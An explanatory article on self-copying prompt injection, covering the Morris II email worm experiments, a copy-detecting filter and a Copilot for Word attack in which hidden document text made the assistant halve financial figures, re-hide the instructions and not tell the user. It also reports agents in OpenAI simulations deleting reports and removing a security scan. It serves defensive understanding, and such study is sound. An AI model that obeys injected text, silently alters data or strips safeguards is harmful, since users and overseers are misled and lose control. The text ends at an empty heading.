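# Prompt injection that persists across AI-generated documents, and why prompting is not a reliable security boundary

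## How an AI assistant reads documents, and what a security boundary is

Prompt injection is text that a large language model treats as an instruction even though whoever supplied it had no authority to give one. A large language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting which piece of text should come next. The assistants in today's word processors, email programs and search engines run on these models and read a great deal of material written by strangers. A sentence in a shared file can therefore change what an assistant does for its user. If the assistant also copies that sentence into the document it is drafting, the new document can affect the next assistant that reads it. A July 2026 disclosure about Microsoft's Copilot for Word described hidden instructions that copy themselves into new documents in this way. Microsoft holds that prompting alone cannot enforce security.

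### One request, from prompt to draft

Suppose an employee opens a blank Word document and asks Copilot to draft a report from three files: a supplier's price list, last quarter's figures and the minutes of a meeting. According to Microsoft's *Draft and add content with Copilot in Word*, she describes what she wants, types a slash to choose a source file, selects Generate and reviews the result, which she can keep, discard or refine.

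Microsoft's *Explore how Microsoft 365 Copilot works* divides the rest into four steps. Copilot receives the prompt from the application. It then adds material to the prompt, which is called grounding. This material can include text from the input files and other content that Copilot has found. Copilot sends the enlarged prompt to the model. It then runs further checks on the model's response, including security and compliance reviews, and sends the response back to Word. The added material may come from well beyond the three files. Microsoft's *What information does Copilot use to answer my prompt* also lists emails, chats, meetings and current web pages as possible sources, depending on licence and settings.

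A model's context is all the text it gets for one task. Besides the request and the retrieved material, the context normally includes a system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions and comes before the user's request. Programmers usually handle these pieces as separate messages, each with a role such as "system", "user" or "assistant", but the model receives them as one sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words). *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, a company that distributes open models, explains that software converts the messages into this sequence and adds special tokens to mark where each message starts and who is speaking. The model then continues the sequence. If the software leaves out the marker that opens the assistant's turn, the model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it.

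In one of the guide's examples, the system message asks for the style of a pirate and the user asks how many helicopters a human can eat. The model replies, in pirate dialect, that humans cannot eat helicopters. It does so because the request for pirate talk came early in the sequence and training had made a pirate's answer the likely continuation, not because any software component looked up a "pirate" setting. The assistant generates the employee's report the same way, from a sequence that contains the developer's instructions, her request, the price list, the figures and the minutes.

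### Labels that nothing enforces

Developers use markers to separate system prompts, user messages, and text that arrives through a tool, such as a web page. The markers are also supposed to indicate priority. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes the convention that system prompts outrank user messages, and that the model should treat tool text as information rather than instructions. But the markers are themselves tokens in the same sequence as everything else, and no separate mechanism makes the model follow them.

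The reason lies in the first two things a model does with its input. It begins by replacing each token with a list of numbers, the token's embedding. Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, point out that a conventional model has one embedding per token, so the word "delete" in the employee's request and the word "delete" in the minutes start out identical. The model has to infer from the surroundings which of them is an order. Next comes attention, the operation by which each position in the sequence gathers information from the others. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, split that sum in two:

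$$\tilde h_c = \sum_{j \in T} \alpha_{cj} W h_j + \sum_{j \in U} \alpha_{cj} W h_j$$

Here $c$ is a position that influences a decision, such as whether to call a tool; $T$ is the set of trusted positions and $U$ the untrusted ones; $h_j$ is the current representation of position $j$; $\alpha_{cj}$ is the weight that $c$ gives it; and $W$ is a matrix the model learned in training. The model applies the same $W$ to both halves and adds the results into a single vector. Setting every weight in the second half to zero would keep the price list from influencing the decision, but doing so throughout the model would leave it unable to write a report about prices.

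From there Pant and colleagues argue that no safeguard working only inside this shared computation can be perfect. Part of the argument concerns how well anyone could recover a text's origin from the model's internal representations. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, the lowest achievable error rate is

$$P_e^{*} = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - \mathrm{TV}),$$

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two kinds of representation lie, from 0 (indistinguishable) to 1 (no overlap). At a TV of 0.98 the best possible detector still errs once in a hundred cases. The formula is a textbook one, and the weight falls on the claim that the overlap is never zero. For single tokens this is obvious, since everyone uses the word "the". For the richer representations deeper in the model the paper assumes it. So the result is a good reason not to expect a guarantee, and it gives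 no idea of how often a particular model will fail.

Ye and colleagues trained small classifiers, called probes, to detect from a model's internal state which role it assigned to a piece of text. The training material was identical text wrapped in different role markers, so the probes could learn only the effect of the markers. The researchers then tested the probes on an ordinary conversation about gardening. The model's reasoning passages registered as reasoning at 85% with the correct markers and at 83% with all markers removed. When the markers and the style of the text conflicted, the assigned role matched the style, and tests on several other models gave similar results. Models evidently do register role markers, but the style of a passage has more influence on the role they assign to it.

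Even an unforgeable label does not reliably stop a model from following injected instructions. Zverev and colleagues changed the model so that each data token's embedding undergoes a fixed rotation. The application applies the rotation according to where the text came from, so nothing written in a file can forge or remove it. Averaged over the models they trained, the success rate of indirect injections fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one benchmark and from 45% to 36% on another. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes the difficulty as making such labels "semantically effective rather than merely decorative". It rates delimiters, role labels and written warnings as useful engineering practice that creates no hard boundary.

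### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

Databases had a very similar problem, but theirs has a fix. Programs query databases in a language called SQL. The *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes software security guidance, gives the standard example of a faulty program. The program looks up an account balance by adding whatever the customer typed as a name to the end of an unfinished query. If someone types a fragment of SQL instead of a name, that fragment becomes part of the query, and the database runs it.

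Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection. The programmer writes the command with a placeholder for the customer's name and passes the name in separately. The command's structure is already fixed when the name arrives, so even if the name contains SQL, the database only searches for a customer with that name.

In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, the developer Simon Willison says prompt injection has the same cause as SQL injection, because everything goes into one string and the model cannot distinguish tokens by their source. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, calls the comparison dangerous in his December 2025 piece, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. They disagree less than it appears, because Willison is describing the cause while David C is concerned with the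 fix. Parameterised queries work because SQL has a formal grammar, which the database applies before it handles any values. A language model has no such stage. Inside it, David C writes, "there is only ever ‘next token’", and he thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever stop prompt injection as completely as parameterised queries stop SQL injection.

Even if someone invented a grammar, a second obstacle would remain. A database treats the value in an SQL placeholder only as data, but the text of the price list has to be able to affect the assistant's output. As Microsoft observes in *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks* (2025), people put text into a model's input because it might influence the output. Users even want the assistant to follow some of the instructions in files. A report template may contain notes on what belongs under each heading, and an employee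 who starts from that template expects the assistant to act on them. The assistant can't tell from a sentence alone whether it has authority, because that depends on who wrote it and what the user meant by including the file.

Delimiters in a prompt are more like escaping in SQL than like parameterised queries. With escaping, the program alters special characters in the input so that the database does not treat them as code. OWASP strongly discourages relying on escaping and says it cannot guarantee protection in every situation. Escaping still has an advantage that prompts lack, because a database has a known set of special characters, while English has no list of words that turn a sentence into an order.

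### Direct and indirect injection, persistence and propagation

In a direct prompt injection, the person typing to the assistant oversteps their authority. In its report on attacks against machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) defines it as a case where the main user adds instructions to higher-trust ones such as the system prompt. Suppose a library chatbot's system prompt limits it to questions about loans and opening hours. A visitor tells the chatbot that the limit no longer applies and asks for a limerick about herons, and the chatbot writes one.

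In an indirect prompt injection, the instruction comes from a third party, inside material that the model reads on the user's behalf. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the concept, which Microsoft calls a cross-prompt or cross-domain injection attack (XPIA). NIST explains that generative models "combine the data and instruction channels", so whoever controls some of the data can try to steer the system. The user is often the victim. In the employee's case, suppose the supplier's price list contains a line asking AI assistants to make all headings green. Her report comes back with green headings that she didn't ask for and can't explain.

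Persistence means that injected instructions remain in storage after the session in which they first acted. Many assistants have a memory, a database of facts and preferences about one user that carries over from chat to chat. The research organisation MITRE lists attempts to plant content in this memory under *Memory* in its catalogue of attacks on AI. In the harmless version, the line in the price list gets the assistant to record that the employee prefers green headings. When she asks for a party invitation a month later, the assistant gives it green headings, even though the price list is no longer in the context.

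Propagation means that the model copies injected instructions into new outputs, which then become carriers themselves. MITRE's *LLM Prompt Self-Replication* describes a prompt that causes the model to reproduce the prompt in its output. Here the employee's report contains both the line about headings and the green headings. When a colleague uses the report as a source for a budget proposal, the proposal picks up both, and the number of carrier documents has grown from one to three.

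MITRE's entry on self-replication mentions spreading and persisting together, and in saved documents they do occur together, but either can happen without the other. A planted memory entry persists without spreading. It affects one person, and deleting one record ends it. Two assistants that relay an instruction in messages nobody saves would spread it without making it persist. When an instruction has spread, someone has to find every copy to clean it up. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), which analyses prompt injections as a form of malware, describes this spread as a move from 1:1 to 1:n, where one successful injection can compromise many systems, including through data that one application stores and another later reads.

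The number of carriers grows if the average number of later documents that use each carrier as a source, multiplied by the fraction of those documents that copy the line, is greater than one. If each carrier is a source for three later documents and one in three copies the line, each carrier produces one new carrier on average, and the spread stays level. If carriers are reused slightly more, or the line is copied slightly more often, the spread grows. Copies also tend to look more trustworthy than the original. For example, the price list came from outside the company, while the report came from a colleague.

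### Boundaries, and two kinds of control

A security boundary separates more trusted parts of a system from less trusted ones, and holds whatever the less trusted side does. *Microsoft Security Servicing Criteria for Windows* defines it as a logical separation between the code and data of domains with different levels of trust, and lists the boundaries Microsoft undertakes to maintain. One is the boundary between users. Suppose Ana and Ben share a computer, and Ben has no permission to open Ana's payroll file. When a program running under Ben's account requests the file, the operating system compares the account with the file's permissions and refuses. Ben can rename his program, rephrase the request or send it ten thousand times without changing the result, because the check depends only on his account and the file's permissions. If he does find a way through, the system has a bug, and a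 sufficiently serious one gets a security update.

Microsoft keeps a separate list of defence-in-depth features, which make attacks harder but may have limitations by design. By default, it does not issue a security update when someone finds a way around one of them. Data Execution Prevention is on this list, even though it strictly forbids the processor from running code from memory set aside for data. A strictly enforced rule is not necessarily a security boundary, because it can leave other routes open to attackers.

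Copilot does have a real security boundary. According to Microsoft's documentation, it can access only what the user already has permission to see. This keeps Ana's payroll out of Ben's drafts, but it doesn't protect against the price list, which the employee was allowed to open and chose herself. File permissions control which texts can enter the context, but not what a text can do once it is there.

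In a 2025 account, Microsoft distinguishes two kinds of safeguards against injection. A probabilistic control makes attacks less likely to succeed but can miss some. Microsoft puts system prompts in this group, along with classifiers that scan incoming text for injections. A deterministic control is ordinary code that applies the same rule every time, whatever the model outputs, and can guarantee that a particular attack will fail. For example, it can block the assistant from displaying links to unapproved sites.

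The difference matters most when an attacker can keep trying. If a filter misses one attempt in a hundred, the chance that at least one of a hundred independent attempts gets through is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%. Real attempts are not independent, because a filter that catches a sentence once will probably catch an exact copy of it, while an attacker who learns from each failure has better odds than independent attempts would give. The file permission has no corresponding probability, because repeating the request does not change the result.

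The drawback of deterministic controls is that they are narrow. Microsoft says that detecting indirect injections deterministically is still an open research problem, so the firm rules have to apply to something else, usually actions. When Copilot drafts an email in Outlook, the user must approve the text and send it herself. No wording in the context can send the email, though it could still produce a draft that she approves without reading closely. Pant and colleagues exempt one such arrangement from their impossibility result, in which a policy engine outside the model decides which tools may run and what may go into memory, and the model's internal state does not directly control that engine.

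## Morris II: the 2024 experiment with self-copying prompts in email assistants

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from one machine to the next, often without anyone clicking on anything. The Morris worm of 1988 was the first to do this across the internet. In March 2024, *Here Comes The AI Worm* (Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, 2024) described Morris II, a worm named after it that consists of instructions in an email that an AI email assistant copies into the emails it writes. Greshake and colleagues had raised the possibility a year earlier, and Cohen, Bitton and Nassi say Morris II was the first such worm anyone built. Newer models have since replaced the ones in the experiment, so its percentages are out of date. Morris II spread from a stored message into a new one and from there into someone else's storage, and the 2026 Word case followed the same route.

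### From one mailbox to the next

The researchers adapted their test assistant from a public tutorial. It used retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a common way to give a model facts that its training did not include. The assistant stored the emails its user sent and received. To draft a reply, it retrieved a fixed number, $k$, of the stored emails most similar to the incoming one and added them to the model's context. To measure similarity, it used a separate model that turned each whole email into a list of numbers, with similar lists for emails on similar subjects.

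Suppose an attacker emails Dana, and her assistant stores the message. A week later, Omar emails Dana a question about a related matter. To draft a reply, her assistant searches her stored mail and retrieves the attacker's email along with several harmless ones. The draft answers Omar's question, but it also contains a copy of the attacker's instructions and some phone numbers from Dana's other correspondence. Dana sends it, Omar's assistant stores it, and the next person who writes to Omar on that subject may get a copy too.

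The attacker receives nothing, because the model writes the body of the email while ordinary code fills in the address. Dana's phone numbers go to Omar instead. In a January 2025 revision, Cohen and colleagues therefore describe the aim as embarrassing people or spreading spam and propaganda. The attacker only needs to be able to send an email, and doesn't need to know which model the assistant runs on or what is in anyone's mailbox.

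The 2024 version also demonstrated an attack on an assistant that automatically chose how to handle incoming mail. Instructions embedded in an image made it forward the message to other people. This worm spreads as soon as it arrives, whereas the reply-writing worm spreads only when somebody writes to Dana about the right subject. In *LLM Prompt Injection Worm*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier called the work "a natural extension of prompt injection". That seems right, since every step in the chain is an ordinary indirect injection whose output becomes someone else's input.

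### How often the instructions spread

The first test used 50 real emails from one author's university account, half of them received and half sent. The researchers took the received emails one at a time, stored the others together with one planted email, and had the assistant write a reply. They did this for ten values of $k$, from 5 to 50, with GPT-4 and Gemini Pro. Their measure of spread is a product:

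$$\text{propagation rate} = \text{retrieval rate} \times \text{replication and payload rate}$$

The retrieval rate is the share of replies for which the search brought up the planted email. The second factor is the share of replies written with that email in the context that contained both the copied instructions and some private data. The instructions had to be copied exactly, so a copy with one altered word counted as a failure, although it might still have worked on the next assistant. Any private data counted as a leak, even a single phone number.

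| Model | Emails retrieved ($k$) | Retrieval rate | Replication and payload rate | Reported spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | 5–15 | 5–10% | 100% | once in 10–20 emails |
| Gemini Pro | 20–30 | 20–60% | 40–80% | once in 2–5 emails |
| Gemini Pro | 35–50 | 65–100% | 0–30% | about once in 10 emails |
| GPT-4 | 5–10 | 5–10% | 100% | once in 10–20 emails |
| GPT-4 | 15–50 | 10–100% | 30–50% | once in 2–5 emails |

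As $k$ grows, the search becomes more likely to bring up the planted email, but the model becomes less likely to act on it. For Gemini Pro, the product of these two rates was highest at middle values of $k$. These figures are rough because each value of $k$ is based on only 25 incoming emails. The last row also looks overstated, since 10% times 50% at its low end gives one email in twenty.

The revision reports a larger experiment. Cohen and colleagues set up mailboxes for 20 employees of Enron, the energy company whose emails are a standard research dataset. Each mailbox held 100 emails plus the planted one. Gemini 1.5 Flash performed three tasks a thousand times each: replying to an email, expanding a draft, and writing a new email from a subject line. With $k$ at 20, the combined rate of retrieval, copying and leaking was about 20% for replies and expanded drafts, which the researchers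 interpreted as spreading to one new mailbox for every five emails. The rate was lower for emails written from a subject line because the subject lines had less in common with the planted email, so the search found it less often.

One in five is a high rate. Dana's mailbox would reach the threshold for growth, one new carrier per carrier, after about five assistant-written emails if each went to someone with a clean mailbox and the same kind of assistant.

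The researchers also tracked the instructions through a chain of 20 mailboxes. They put the planted email into the context themselves at every step, so this test left out retrieval and measured only whether the copies survived. The replication and payload rate stayed above 90% up to the eleventh step, then fell to between 40% and 80% by the end, depending on $k$. With $k$ fixed at 10, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate stayed at around 100% throughout, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's fell to 64% by the twentieth step, an average loss of about 2% per step.

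The leaked data was less reliable than the copies of the prompt. When instructed to provide email addresses, Gemini 1.5 Flash returned some that appeared nowhere in its context. The share of invented addresses was 26% when the context held ten emails and 37% when it held a hundred. Often the model had guessed an address from a name in an old thread.

### A mailbox of a hundred emails

The experiment gives good evidence about the models. It tested commercial models through the same kind of interface that developers use, and they copied injected instructions faithfully for many steps in a row. The experiment gives much weaker evidence about how fast a worm would spread through real mailboxes, mainly because of retrieval.

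In the Enron test, the search returned 20 of about 100 emails, so an email chosen at random would have been among them about 20% of the time. The combined rate was also about 20%, so the planted email did roughly as well as chance. When the search returned 60% of a mailbox, the planted email did worse than chance, appearing in the results 57.1% of the time with Google's software for comparing emails and 19.9% of the time with the smallest alternative. In a mailbox of 20,000 emails, 20 results would be one email in a thousand. Because the search selects emails by similarity, a planted email on a much-discussed subject would appear far more often than that, but there is no reason to expect it to appear 20% of the time.

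This obstacle matters less for documents. When an employee picks a supplier's price list as a source for her report, she puts it into the model's context herself, so a search does not have to retrieve the injected instructions first. The model still has to copy them into its output, the step with the highest success rates in the laboratory.

The test assistant also lacked protections that a commercial product might have. It passed the retrieved emails straight to the model, and Cohen and colleagues counted each draft as sent. A careful user would have noticed something wrong, since the draft plainly showed both the copied instructions and the list of private data. Cohen and colleagues concede that the leaked data would remain visible to a human reader even if an attacker hid the instructions. How much this helps depends on how carefully people read drafts before sending them, which the experiment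 did not test because it involved no users.

The researchers argued that the email assistants in Microsoft Copilot and Google's Gemini for Workspace had the features the worm needs, most importantly a store that takes in new messages automatically. They kept the experiments for the 2024 paper and its revision in the laboratory to avoid releasing a worm, and reported their findings to OpenAI and Google. The code repository for the peer-reviewed version, *Here Comes the AI Worm* (Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, 2025), lists an end-to-end demonstration on Gemini Workspace, so the work is no longer strictly confined to the laboratory. Such a demonstration shows that the attack chain can work in a product but gives little indication of how often it would.

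### A detector that looks for copying

When a prompt copies itself, a long stretch of the model's input reappears in its output. Cohen and colleagues built a detector, the Virtual Donkey, that looks for this repetition. After the model drafts an email, ordinary code compares the draft with each email in the context, using three standard measures of overlap based on shared runs of words, near matches and the longest sequence common to both texts. A small classifier takes the highest score on each measure and decides whether to warn the user. The detector needs little computation because it doesn't make a second call to a language model.

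The researchers used a set of 10,000 emails, half of which contained copied instructions. They trained the classifier on 70% of the set and tested it on the rest. It caught every email with copied instructions (a true positive rate of 1.0) and wrongly flagged 1.5% of the harmless ones (a false positive rate of 0.015). In a real mailbox, emails with copied instructions would be much rarer than in the test set. If one email in a thousand contained them, the user would see about fifteen false alarms for every correct detection.

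Cohen and colleagues also report that the detector is robust to material unlike its training data, but their detailed results are more mixed. The middle columns below show its performance at the classifier's default setting, and the last column shows the false positive rate when that setting is adjusted to catch every copy.

| Test material | True positive rate | False positive rate | False positive rate when catching every copy |
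|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to the training data | 1.000 | 0.028 | 0.015 |
| New payload: a change of persona | 1.000 | 0.012 | 0.006 |
| New payload: advertising | 0.999 | 0.016 | 0.877 |
| New payload: phishing | 0.993 | 0.013 | 0.822 |
| Unfamiliar injected instructions | 0.988 | 0.026 | 0.486 |
| A different mailbox (Hillary Clinton's emails) | 0.936 | 0.123 | 0.864 |

At the default setting, the detector works well on new payloads and new instructions, but noticeably worse on a different person's mail, where it misses about one copy in sixteen and flags an eighth of the harmless emails. The last column is troubling because the researchers want to catch every copy. On most unfamiliar material, that would require flagging between half and nearly nine-tenths of harmless emails, so many that users would ignore the warnings.

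The researchers did not test the detector against attackers who know how it works, and they say it makes an attack more laborious, which means it is a probabilistic control. Its 2025 successor, DonkeyRail, has similar figures, with a true positive rate of 1.0 and a false positive rate of 0.017, and adds 7.6 to 38.3 milliseconds per email. Either detector would probably work less well on office documents than on email, because a report drafted from three source files is supposed to repeat parts of them, so much of the overlap is harmless.

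### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

The peer-reviewed version renamed the worm RAGworm and estimated that each infected mailbox infects 20 others within one to three days, depending on how much email its user sends. At the earlier rate of one success in five, infecting 20 mailboxes would take a hundred assistant-written emails, each to a different person. That would be a lot of email for most office workers, so the estimate fits either a very busy mailbox or a worm that succeeds more often than the earlier one.

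Later studies moved from email assistants to agents, which are programs that let a model carry out a task over many steps with tools such as a file system or a chat channel. *AgentWorm* (2026) found that the quality of the copies depended on how the agents passed them on. When a model had to write the text out again, the wording drifted from copy to copy. This made exact-string searches less likely to find the copies, but it also eroded their meaning, which limited how far they could spread without help. The fall after the eleventh step in the Morris II chain is consistent with this.

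*Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) describes a worm that spreads between different agent frameworks through saved files, without human action. The paper credits Morris II with establishing the threat, but objects that its attack was handmade, was tied to one kind of application, and did not persist between sessions. The last objection seems unfair, because the planted email stayed in the mailbox, where a later search could find it, and that is persistence in the ordinary sense.

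On September 25, 2026, OpenAI reported that an automated system for finding weaknesses in its models had come across self-copying injections in June, according to *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026). In simulated tasks, agents copied injected instructions into outgoing emails, files, code comments and Slack messages. Most of the agents ran on research models based on GPT-5.4-mini, and the one in the Slack task ran on GPT-5.5. One agent also deleted a folder of reports, and another removed a security scan from a build script.

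These results are narrower than the word "worm" suggests. Cross notes that the published examples show one agent reproducing the instructions, not a chain of agents, so OpenAI showed only the first step of a process that Cohen and colleagues had followed for twenty steps. OpenAI saw no effects outside the simulations, and 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 上线新站披露多起智能体失控事件*, a report for the Chinese technology site DoNews, adds that there was no known case in the real world. Morris II had done much the same in email assistants more than two years earlier, although OpenAI said it was publishing because this type of attack was new. The newer part is that the copying happened with 2026 models, in agents that can delete files as well as write text. OpenAI has since made self-copying an explicit target for its automated attacker, to train future models to resist it.

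## Copilot for Word: hidden instructions that copy themselves into new documents

On July 28, 2026, two months before OpenAI published those simulations, Håkon Måløy, a Norwegian data scientist with a doctorate in applied machine learning, disclosed that hidden instructions could copy themselves through Copilot for Word. *Context Collapse, Part 3* (2026) describes how such instructions in one document can make Copilot change the document it is drafting or editing and copy the instructions into it. That document then affects the next Copilot user who draws on it. Earlier parts of the series covered Copilot's memory and Outlook email, where injected instructions influenced one person's assistant but did not spread from file to file. When Måløy published Part 3, Microsoft had confirmed the behaviour and tried two fixes, but the attack still worked.

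### The market analysis and the financial report

Måløy illustrates the attack with the example of an employee preparing a financial report. She downloads a market analysis from a website she trusts, unaware that an attacker has compromised the site and that the document contains hidden instructions. She gives the analysis to Copilot as source material. Copilot changes the company's internal figures in her draft and copies the hidden instructions into it. She shares the report, which looks legitimate, with her colleagues. When one of them later uses it as a source for another report, Copilot alters that report too and copies the instructions into it, although the website and the original analysis are no longer involved.

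The altered figures are the company's own. A market analysis with invented numbers would mislead the employee about the market, but injected instructions can change what Copilot writes about anything in its context, including material from accurate sources, so she could check every number in the market analysis and still end up with a false report.

The employee and the website are illustrations. TechRadar's *Expert warns this dangerous Microsoft Word worm can burrow into Copilot* reports that in the actual demonstration, Copilot halved every financial figure in a quarterly report. Copilot also added the instructions to the finished document, hidden from readers, and didn't tell the user about either change.

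Halved figures can be hard to notice because they stay consistent with each other. Suppose the true figures are revenue of 8 million, costs of 6 million and a profit of 2 million, and the altered report gives 4, 3 and 1 million. Revenue minus costs still equals profit, and profit is still a quarter of revenue. To notice the change, a reader has to compare the report with the ledger or last quarter's report, or remember roughly what the figures should be.

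The error would be easier to notice in the next report. If a colleague's draft takes its revenue figure from the altered report and Copilot halves it again, the original 8 million becomes 2 million. Figures that the colleague takes from an unaffected file are halved only once, so the two sets are inconsistent. Someone would probably notice this particular change after a few reports, but a company may act on the first one.

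### From source file to carrier

The attack starts only when the malicious document's text enters Copilot's context. The simplest way is for the user to attach the file, but Copilot can also find files on its own. Microsoft's *Edit with Copilot in Word* explains that editing relies on Work IQ, a service that connects Copilot to a person's files, emails and meetings. According to iTnews' *Microsoft can't kill dogged researcher's Copilot for Word worm*, Copilot can find the malicious document while searching the user's OneDrive, Microsoft's online file storage, for relevant material. The employee might have saved the market analysis months earlier and forgotten about it.

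An attacker who relies on the user attaching a file only needs her to think it is useful. If the attacker relies on Copilot's search instead, the file must be in storage that Copilot can search on her behalf, and it must look relevant to her request. The same retrieval step limited Morris II. Search is therefore less reliable for the attacker, but it is also harder for the user to guard against, because she can't inspect a file before Copilot reads it if she doesn't know that Copilot will choose it.

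Copilot then strips out colour and font size before the text reaches the model, as The Next Web's *A hidden line in a Word doc can rewrite your numbers* explains. The attacker used that formatting to make the instructions blend into the page, so without it the model receives the hidden sentences in the same form as the visible ones. Discarding formatting is a reasonable way to prepare text for a language model, which mostly needs the words, but here it also removes the only clue that readers could not see the instructions.

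The model receives the instructions whether or not they are hidden, but hiding them makes the employee less likely to notice them when she skims the market analysis.

The next stage is the least certain because it depends on the model, which may follow an instruction on one occasion and ignore it on another. In Måløy's account, Copilot "may interpret those instructions as part of the user's request", which is possible because the model receives both in one sequence. An open request such as "Draft a report from these files" probably helps the attacker, because it leaves most of the decisions to the assistant and a passage about how to write the report fits naturally into it.

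If the model treats the text as part of the request, it changes the draft and copies the instructions into it. Because Copilot discarded the colour and size when it read the source, the copied text is not automatically hidden. Copilot has to format the text again to hide it, and it can do so because Microsoft presents the editing feature as a way to write and format content directly in the document. An assistant that could return only plain text might still copy the instructions, but the user would see them at the end of her report. Smith's *Copilot Word AI Worm Can Spread Hidden Prompts Between Documents* reproduces one of Måløy's screenshots with the wording blurred. It shows the copied passage near the bottom of a Copilot-generated report, with the text selected to make it visible.

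The employee's report is now a carrier document. Storing, emailing or reading it doesn't trigger the hidden instructions, although its false figures can mislead readers. The instructions take effect again only when someone uses the report in another Copilot task, which could be the next morning or a year later.

### Receiving or opening the file is not enough

Some coverage made the attack sound more automatic than this. McCann (2026), in *Hidden Prompt Can Make Microsoft Copilot Spread Through Word Docs*, quotes a summary that says, "Simply opening or referencing the poisoned document is enough." The part about opening is wrong. Smith points out that the published test did not show that receiving, previewing or opening a document has any effect. The Next Web likewise says that each step of the spread requires another round of drafting or editing with the file in the model's context.

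People can easily confuse opening a carrier with asking Copilot to work on it, because in daily work the two may happen seconds apart. When an employee opens a carrier in Word and reads it herself, Word only displays the text. If she then asks Copilot to tidy up the second paragraph, Copilot presumably has to read the document to edit it, and the hidden instructions could then affect what it does.

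"Virus" might be a better word than "worm", since each copy needs a person to start a Copilot task, and a virus, unlike a worm, needs someone to run or open something. The security company HiddenLayer made this distinction about its own CopyPasta License Attack, in which hidden instructions copy themselves through the files of software projects. In a Decrypt article reposted by MEXC, HiddenLayer researcher Kenneth Yeung classes CopyPasta as a virus. Måløy's use of "worm" follows Morris II. The label matters less than the dependence on people, which limits the attack's spread to the rate at which employees write reports from other reports, whereas a worm that needs no human action can cross a network overnight.

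The attack also differs from ordinary Word viruses, which usually rely on macros (small programs stored inside a document) or on a flaw in Word that lets an attacker run code. Måløy's document contains only text, and Copilot does the damage through features the user is allowed to use. An antivirus scan can therefore correctly report that the file contains no malware. Smith recommends continuing to scan for ordinary malware, since a file could contain both malware and hidden instructions, but a clean result is no evidence that the text is safe to give to an assistant.

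The attacker needs no access to the victim's Microsoft account. Måløy says that attackers "only need to share a malicious document with the victim." The attacker has little control after that, because he has to write the instructions before he knows when an employee will use the file or what she will ask for. In the published demonstration, he also receives nothing back. The attack makes the company's documents less accurate, which would suit someone who wants to cause bad decisions better than someone who wants to steal information.

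### Why the chain outlives the original file

iTnews reports that the chain continued to work after the original malicious file was gone. Copilot had written the instructions themselves into the new document, not a link back to the market analysis, so deleting the analysis or repairing the website would not affect the employee's report. After the colleague has used her report, deleting it would not affect his.

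The copy also looks more trustworthy than the market analysis did. The financial report has the employee's name on it, sits in the company's own storage and reaches her colleagues from her real address. People usually guard against malicious attachments by checking who sent the file and whether the sender is genuine. That check doesn't reveal the problem here, because the employee did write the report, with Copilot's help, and would truthfully confirm that she sent it.

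This copying weakens the simplest of Måløy's recommendations to organisations, which is to treat outside documents as untrusted when using them with Copilot. A company that followed this rule strictly would keep the market analysis out of the first draft, and the hidden instructions would not spread. But if one employee forgets, the rule doesn't help at the next step, because the hidden instructions are now in an internal document. Måløy also recommends reviewing any attached document before starting a Copilot task and reviewing Copilot's output before sharing or reusing it. Both reviews cover internal files too, but they require people to distrust their colleagues' reports every time, and people rarely keep that up for long.

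Reviewers need to do more than read the document. Word's Document Inspector can flag text formatted with Word's "Hidden" setting, but Smith, citing Microsoft, says it misses some methods of concealment, including the one Måløy used. He suggests making a copy of the document and setting all its text to the automatic colour, or exporting it as plain text, so that the reader sees roughly what the model would see. Hidden text alone doesn't prove an attack, since templates, redactions, accessibility work and formatting mistakes can also leave it in a document.

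Finding altered figures requires a different check. When Copilot edits an existing report, Word's version history or comparison tool can show which numbers changed. A newly generated report has no earlier version, so someone has to compare its numbers with the records they came from. This takes a few minutes for the half-dozen figures in a summary, but for a forty-page report it could take as much time as Copilot saved.

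Cleaning up after the attack is also difficult. Malwarebytes' *Hidden prompt turns Microsoft Copilot into an AI worm* (2026) notes that the attack can be hard to trace because legitimate users create and edit the infected documents. An investigator would find a series of normal files and would need to know which ones were used to create which others. Smith advises companies to stop sharing the suspicious source and every Copilot document derived from it, and to record the prompt, source files, user and time for each one. Måløy proposes storing this record in the generated documents themselves.

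Smith also advises restoring a known good version instead of deleting only the suspicious line. Deleting the hidden instructions stops the report from affecting other drafts but leaves the revenue at the halved figure of 4 million, while correcting only the revenue leaves the instructions in place.

Malwarebytes says that Copilot appends the full prompt to the new document, so investigators who find one affected document could search the company's other files for the same text. This works only if the copies are exact, and in *AgentWorm*'s agent experiments the wording changed whenever a model had to reproduce it.

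### Among the first

Måløy credits Morris II with showing self-copying prompts in email assistants. He says that, to his knowledge, his own work is "among the first public demonstrations" of a worm that spreads through documents during normal use of a mainstream commercial office suite.

The claim needs the words "through documents" because it would otherwise conflict with the later work on Morris II, whose code repository lists a demonstration on Google's Gemini Workspace, also a mainstream office suite. It needs "office suite" because of CopyPasta, in which HiddenLayer had already hidden instructions in files such as README.md and LICENSE.txt and shown that AI coding tools could copy them into other projects. Such files accompany most software projects and are documents too, although few people outside software development open them.

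With these qualifications, the claim seems sound. Willison (2026), in *AI Worming through Word*, writes that people have long hidden text in documents to influence AI systems, and that job applicants now do it in their applications, but that this was the first case he had seen of such text being designed to copy itself. The idea surprised few specialists. Joos (2026), in *A security researcher built a self-spreading worm that hides inside Word docs*, recalls that the AI researcher Andreas Kirsch had recently joked that he wished someone would build exactly this worm to convince people who doubt AI security risks are real.

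### What Måløy demonstrated and what he inferred

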